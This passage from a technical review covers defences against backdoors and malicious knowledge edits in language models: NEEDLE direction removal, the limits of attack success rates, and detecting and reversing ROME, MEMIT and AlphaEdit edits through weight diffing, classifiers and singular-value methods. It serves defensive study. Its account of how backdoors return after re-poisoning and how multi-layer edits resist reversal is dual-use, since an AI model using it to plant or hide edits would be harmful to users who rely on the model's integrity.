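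Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without training. At each layer, it subtracts the average internal vector for ordinary responses from the average for triggered ones, then makes a small correction to get a backdoor direction b. The simplest version removes the component along b from the matrices that write to the residual stream. GPT-6 Astra used the same operation against repetition, but with a strength of 6 instead of 1.

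The backdoor direction overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it from Gemma with this simple version raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points in one test. NEEDLE therefore preserves four refusal directions, which reduced the increase to 5.8 points. Backdoors that cause refusals were the hardest to remove, with up to 15.5% still succeeding, because the refusals they cause resemble the ones the model should keep.

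The choice of layers again involves a trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving the model's capability. NEEDLE normally edits layers 12 to 34. When Kim and colleagues edited all of Gemma's layers from 1 to 34, the attack success rate in the insult test fell from 3% to 0%, but the loss of capability rose from 0.2% to 4.1%. The trigger's effect on the average internal vector becomes stronger from the middle layers onwards, so editing only those layers removes most of the backdoor with less damage.

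### What a low attack success rate leaves open

All these rates come from experiments in which the researchers knew the trigger. A recipient who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the rate, and testing one known trigger reveals nothing about others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, calls complete removal an unsolved problem. According to the report, the programme's defences can reduce the threat, but weaknesses may remain. Networks also develop trigger-like weaknesses on their own, the report adds, for instance by associating cows with grass, and attackers can exploit these without having altered the model.

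A low attack success rate also does not mean that the network gives the right answer. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of clean stop signs, but a backdoor makes it label stop signs with a sticker as speed limits. After a defence, it labels only 1% of the signs with stickers as speed limits, which is the attack success rate. But it labels just 45% of them as stop signs, so the sticker still halves its accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues separately measured how often defended networks classified images with the trigger correctly, and found that this varied widely, even for the two best methods.

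Conversely, a high rate of compliance with harmful requests need not come from a backdoor. In *BackdoorLLM*, an unmodified Mistral model complied with about 84% of harmful test requests, and the backdoored versions complied with an average of 89% when the trigger was present, so removing the backdoor perfectly would still leave a rate of about 84%.

A backdoor may return quickly if the network is later trained on poisoned data. Sha and colleagues used super-fine-tuning to lower the success rate of the BadNets attack from 95.4% to 7.3%, then trained the network on poisoned data again. The rate rose to 93.5% within two epochs, whereas a network that had never had the backdoor needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. The other defences they tested had the same weakness. An attacker would need to poison the later training data to exploit this, but the faster return suggests that tuning had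 suppressed the backdoor without fully erasing it.

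## Finding and reversing edits by inspecting the model

A defender can fine-tune a network without knowing whether it contains an edit or where the edit is. Alternatively, the defender can look for the edit. The difficulty depends mainly on whether the defender has the original weights.

### With the original weights

A defender who has both the original and edited models can subtract one set of weights from the other to find every edited layer, then restore those layers exactly by copying back the original weights. A rank-one change to a single MLP output matrix suggests the edit was made with ROME, while changes to the output matrices of several neighbouring MLPs suggest MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

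If someone fine-tuned the model after editing it, the difference between its current and original weights includes both changes, so restoring the original weights removes the fine-tuning along with the edit.

An owner who knows the edited fact but has kept no copy of the weights can edit the fact back. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, tested this by running the same editor twice, the second time with the old and new answers swapped. With ROME, if both edits use the same key kₑ, the two changes add up to

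(v₂ − Wkₑ)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ),

where W is the original matrix and v₂ is the value that the second edit writes. The sum is zero only if v₂ equals the original output, Wkₑ. But ROME searches for any value that produces the old answer, so it usually leaves a remainder. In the earlier 2-by-2 example, the original output was (1, 1). If the second edit writes (1, 0.5), the matrix becomes [1 0; −0.1 0.6] instead of returning to [1 0; 0 1].

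The remainder seldom affects the edited fact. In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, reversal made the old answer more probable than the new one again in 99.9% of cases, and in at least 96% of reworded prompts. Typical perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by less than 0.04%. In rare cases, however, the model collapsed. The worst perplexity after a ROME reversal in GPT-J was more than a million times the original. Caddeo and colleagues saw no such collapses with MEMIT.

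### Detecting an edited fact

A recipient who has only the edited model can start by testing particular facts. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones. The classifier uses the last layer's vector and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, both taken at the last token of a reworded prompt. The training set had only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

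The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that are edited) with recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flags). On models without edits, the classifier scored between 46% and 50%, about the same as guessing.

| Editor | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% | 96.6% | 92.7% |
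| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 53.6% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 67.7% |

ROME edits are detectable because they make the model too confident in the new answer, as with "Apple" in the Windows Mobile example. MEND edits are harder to detect because they also make the model more confident about unedited facts.

The classifier's precision would be lower in a realistic search, where edits are rare. For ROME on CounterFact in GPT-J, precision was 91.2% and recall 90.2%. If the test set was evenly split between edited and unedited facts, the classifier wrongly flagged about 8.7% of the unedited ones. At these rates, in a list of 10,000 facts with 10 edits, it would find about 9 of the edits and wrongly flag about 870 unedited facts.

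The defender also needs to know the base model, the editing method and a list of suspect facts beforehand, but not which edits were made to that particular model. A classifier trained on edits to the base model worked almost as well on edits to an instruction-tuned version, with an F1 of 95% instead of 96.6% for ROME on zsRE in GPT-2 XL. But the researchers edited published models that had already been tuned, so the test does not cover edits that fine-tuning has weakened. Classifiers transferred less reliably between datasets. For MALMEN in GPT-2 XL, one trained on zsRE scored only 6.8% on CounterFact.

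The classifier predicts whether a fact was edited, not which layers were changed, but the same features give some indication of where the edit is. When the researchers took vectors from different layers, edited and unedited facts started to separate only after the edited layers.

### Finding the edited layer

The weights can sometimes show which layer was edited. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the rows within each MLP output matrix. Because a ROME edit has rank one, it adds a multiple of the same vector to every row. If most of these multiples have the same sign, the rows become more alike. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.92.

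In the two GPT models, more than 80% of the rows moved in the same direction. The average similarity between rows in GPT-2 XL rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the kind of fact, so the edited matrix was easy to distinguish from those in other layers. In Llama 3 8B, about half of the rows moved in each direction. Pairs of rows that moved in the same direction roughly cancelled out pairs that moved in opposite directions, so the average gave no useful signal.

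A second test relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The u vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the v vectors. Each singular value σ gives the size of its component, and the components are ordered from largest to smallest. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of the top components and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same Wikipedia text. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original one. The difference was smaller in Llama 3, which gave 1.84 and 1.36.

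This test compared an edited matrix with its original. A recipient without the original would have to compare different layers of the same model, and their counts may differ even without an edit. It might be simpler to start with the layers that common editing packages edit by default.

### Why an edit appears among the top components

A rank-one edit can be small relative to the whole matrix and still be larger than any single component of that matrix. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 singular values, all equal to 1. Its overall size is √4096 = 64. A rank-one edit of size 6 is about 9% of that, but six times as large as any single component.

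A diagonal matrix with positive entries shows what happens next, because its singular values are simply the entries on the diagonal. Let the original matrix have the diagonal (6, 2, 1). The edited prompt has the key (0, 1, 1), and the model gives the old answer when the second output is larger than the third. An unrelated prompt has the key (1, 0, 0). Compare an edit that adds 9 to the last diagonal entry with one that adds only 3, as might happen if three layers shared the work:

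| Matrix | Diagonal | Output for the edited prompt | Answer | Output for the unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (6, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | Old | (6, 0, 0) |
| Edit of 9 | (6, 2, 10) | (0, 2, 10) | New | (6, 0, 0) |
| Edit of 9, top component removed | (6, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | Old | (6, 0, 0) |
| Edit of 3 | (6, 2, 4) | (0, 2, 4) | New | (6, 0, 0) |
| Edit of 3, top component removed | (0, 2, 4) | (0, 2, 4) | New | (0, 0, 0) |
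| Edit of 3, top two removed | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | Old | (0, 0, 0) |

Removing the top component reverses the large edit, except that the last entry of the matrix is now 0 instead of its original 1. The small edit is only the second-largest component. Removing it along with the top one restores the old answer but destroys the output for the unrelated prompt.

Real edits rarely line up with a single component. In GPT-2 XL, the top component was nearly parallel to the ROME edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In GPT-J, the first two components had similarities of 0.77 and 0.45. In Llama 3, the first four had similarities between 0.20 and 0.37, so the edit was spread over several components.

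### Removing the top components

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues removed the top components from the edited matrix. This method needs no training and no information about the edited fact, but the defender must know which matrix to change. They tested it on 310 successful ROME edits, one at a time, and compared the resulting model's next token with the original model's. The table also gives the KL divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

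| Model | Original token returns, 1 removed | Original token returns, 15 removed | New answer remains, 15 removed | KL divergence before | KL divergence, 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 93.9% | 1.0% | 6.04 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 78.7% | 2.3% | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.6% | 24.5% | 8.99 | 1.53 |

Removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old output. The test for restoration is also lenient, because it checks only one token. For the prompt "Malha, in", the original GPT-J continued with "the state of São" and the repaired model with "the north of the country". Both begin with "the", so the test counts the repair as a success.

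Removing components had small side effects in the one test of general ability. With 15 components removed, Llama 3 did as well as the edited model on six benchmarks, including grammar, sentiment and general knowledge. Because the baseline was the edited model, this comparison would not show any damage from the edit itself.

Other editors require very different settings. The table gives the number of components per edited matrix that worked best for single edits:

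| Editor | Model | Components removed | Original token returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 74% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 1 | 71% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 54 | 75% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 55% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 64% |

The researchers could choose how many components to remove because they knew the original outputs, which a recipient of the edited model would not. A wrong choice can sharply reduce the success rate, which fell from 71% to 11% for MEND in GPT-J when a second component was removed. For AlphaEdit in Llama 3, the best setting removes 2,162 of each edited matrix's 4,096 components. AlphaEdit's edits probably need so many removals because its projection keeps them out of the directions that ordinary keys use most. The benchmark test covered only ROME with 15 removals, so it did not measure the damage from removing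 2,162.

### Reading the new answer from the weights

A defender who removes the top components still does not know what the edit was. To recover the new answer, Youssef and colleagues built EditScope, which trains one layer of the model and always uses the same five meaningless tokens as input. During training, they inserted 600 edited matrices one after another, and the layer learned to make the model output the answer each edit had planted.

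EditScope identified the planted answer in 91% to 99% of new ROME edits, depending on the model, and in 87% to nearly 100% of edits to kinds of fact absent from the training set. It also worked on MEND, and on MEMIT in Qwen2.5 (91%), but it identified at most 3% of the answers planted by AlphaEdit.

Obtaining the training matrices is a practical obstacle. Youssef and colleagues made them by editing the original model, but a defender who has the original can instead find the edit by subtracting its weights from the edited model's. A defender without the original would have to make the training edits on top of the unknown one, which Youssef and colleagues did not test.

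### Reversing only selected edits

A model may contain useful corrections as well as harmful edits, and removing whole components can erase both. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, developed a more selective method. It requires a list of the facts to reverse, which the defender has to obtain by detection, and a reworded prompt for each. It then proceeds as follows:

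1. Decompose the edited matrix and select its top components, 256 in GPT-2 XL and 512 in larger models.
2. Build a reference model without any of these components, as a rough guide to the original outputs.
3. Give every entry of the selected u and v vectors a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the entry.
4. Train the gates so that the model's predictions for the listed facts match those of the reference, with a penalty for changing the matrix's output at tokens other than the last one of the subject's name.

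Gates can separate edits that share a component. Suppose a component has σ = 10 and v = (0.6, 0.8), and two edits have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The component contributes 6 to the first edit's output and 8 to the second's. Deleting the component removes both contributions, but setting the gate on the second entry of v to 0 removes only the second.

The method then rescales each gated vector to its original length. In this tiny example, rescaling would raise the first contribution from 6 to 10, but real singular vectors have thousands of entries, and the adjustment can be much smaller. Without rescaling, the share of other edits that stayed unchanged in GPT-2 XL fell from 74% to 61%.

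MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers, working from the lowest to the highest, so the method repairs the layers one at a time in the opposite order. It writes each repaired matrix back into the model before moving down, so that each layer's gates are trained with the layers above it already repaired.

### Single-layer and multi-layer edits

Jiang and colleagues inserted 100 facts and then reversed 50 of them. The table shows CounterFact results on reworded prompts, averaged over two runs. The first three percentages are the share of next tokens that match the original model's on the 50 facts to be reversed. The last is the share that match the edited model's on the other 50.

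| Model | Editor | Before reversal | After gated reversal | Reference model | Other edits unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 21% | 96% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 47% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 31% | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 35% | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 31% | 84% | 84% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 24% | 62% | 63% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 28% | 76% | 79% | 84% |
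| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 21% | 59% | 61% | 55% |

MEMIT's multi-layer edits were harder to reverse than ROME's single-layer edits in all four models. The number of layers probably explains this better than MEMIT's solving for all facts together, which ROME does not do. SimIE, which adapts ROME to handle many facts in a single layer, gave results close to ROME's, with 74% to 98% of the original tokens restored. A direct test would vary the number of layers within one method.

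Jiang and colleagues suggest that the parts of a multi-layer edit become entangled, so repairing one layer at a time cannot fully undo their joint effect. The reference column shows that in GPT-J, removing all of the top components from every edited layer restored only 40% of the original tokens, so the gates also had a poor target. Spreading an edit makes each part smaller, as in the diagonal example, and the defender has to remove ordinary components from several matrices to remove the edit.

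Layer-by-layer gating seems to harm the other edits. Jiang and colleagues compared it with using AlphaEdit to write the reference model's predictions back into the same MEMIT-edited GPT-J. AlphaEdit restored 41% of the original tokens, about as many as gating did, but left 94% of the other edits unchanged, compared with 58% for gating.

The results also depend on the dataset. With MEMIT edits from zsRE, the gates restored at least 97% of the original tokens in every model except Llama 3, where they restored 47%. On the same dataset, the gates often preserved other edits better than AlphaEdit did. Multi-layer edits can therefore sometimes be reversed, but the results are less predictable.

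Success on reworded prompts also overstates how much of an edit is gone. After reversal of ROME edits from CounterFact, the exact prompts used for editing produced the original token in only 46% to 59% of cases, up from at most 5% before. Reversal was also harder with larger numbers of edits. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the gates restored 30% of the selected CounterFact tokens and left only 28% of the other edits unchanged.

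### Detection compared with reversal

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark of harmful edits, that edits are easier to detect than to undo. Ordinary tests of ability do not help find them. After ROME inserted false facts into Llama 3 8B, the model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 62.2% to 61.1%. A classifier like the one in *Has this Fact been Edited?* detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but it needed training for each editing method and did not transfer well to unfamiliar ones.

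The benchmark's evidence on reversal is narrower because Mao and colleagues tested only in-context edits, which put the false statement in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Special prompts partly reversed these edits, but the results were unstable. Mao and colleagues also state that weight edits are hard to undo without the original model, but they did not test this. The results for MEMIT in GPT-J support their claim, but those for ROME in GPT-2 XL show that it does not always hold.

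### Comparison with fine-tuning

No study discussed here applies both fine-tuning and spectral reversal to the same edited models, so the two methods can only be compared across separate experiments that use different measures.

| | Fine-tuning | Removing top components | Gated reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the defender know the layer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data needed | Training examples | None | A prompt for each fact to reverse |
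| Return of the old answer | Uncertain, and a third answer may appear | 63% to 94% of first tokens for ROME | 76% to 96% of first tokens for ROME |
| Damage elsewhere | Can change behaviour throughout the model | Little in one test with 15 components | Changed 10% to 26% of other ROME edits |
| Multi-layer edits | From no loss to near-total loss | 55% to 75% of first tokens for single MEMIT edits | 40% to 82% of first tokens for MEMIT on CounterFact |

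Spectral reversal's clearest advantage over fine-tuning is that it can often bring back the old answer, because it removes the edit's own component and leaves most of the original matrix in place. Fine-tuning may only replace the planted answer with a third one, as in the Windows Mobile example.

Fine-tuning has an advantage over inspection when the defender does not know which layer was edited or by what method. It can also weaken a multi-layer edit without the defender having to separate its parts, although full fine-tuning left MEMIT's edits in GPT-J almost intact.

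A recipient may also get a model that somebody edited and then fine-tuned. The experiments on tracing and spectral reversal all used freshly edited weights. Light fine-tuning might leave a large ROME component near the top of the decomposition, but it could obscure the smaller components of a MEMIT or AlphaEdit edit.
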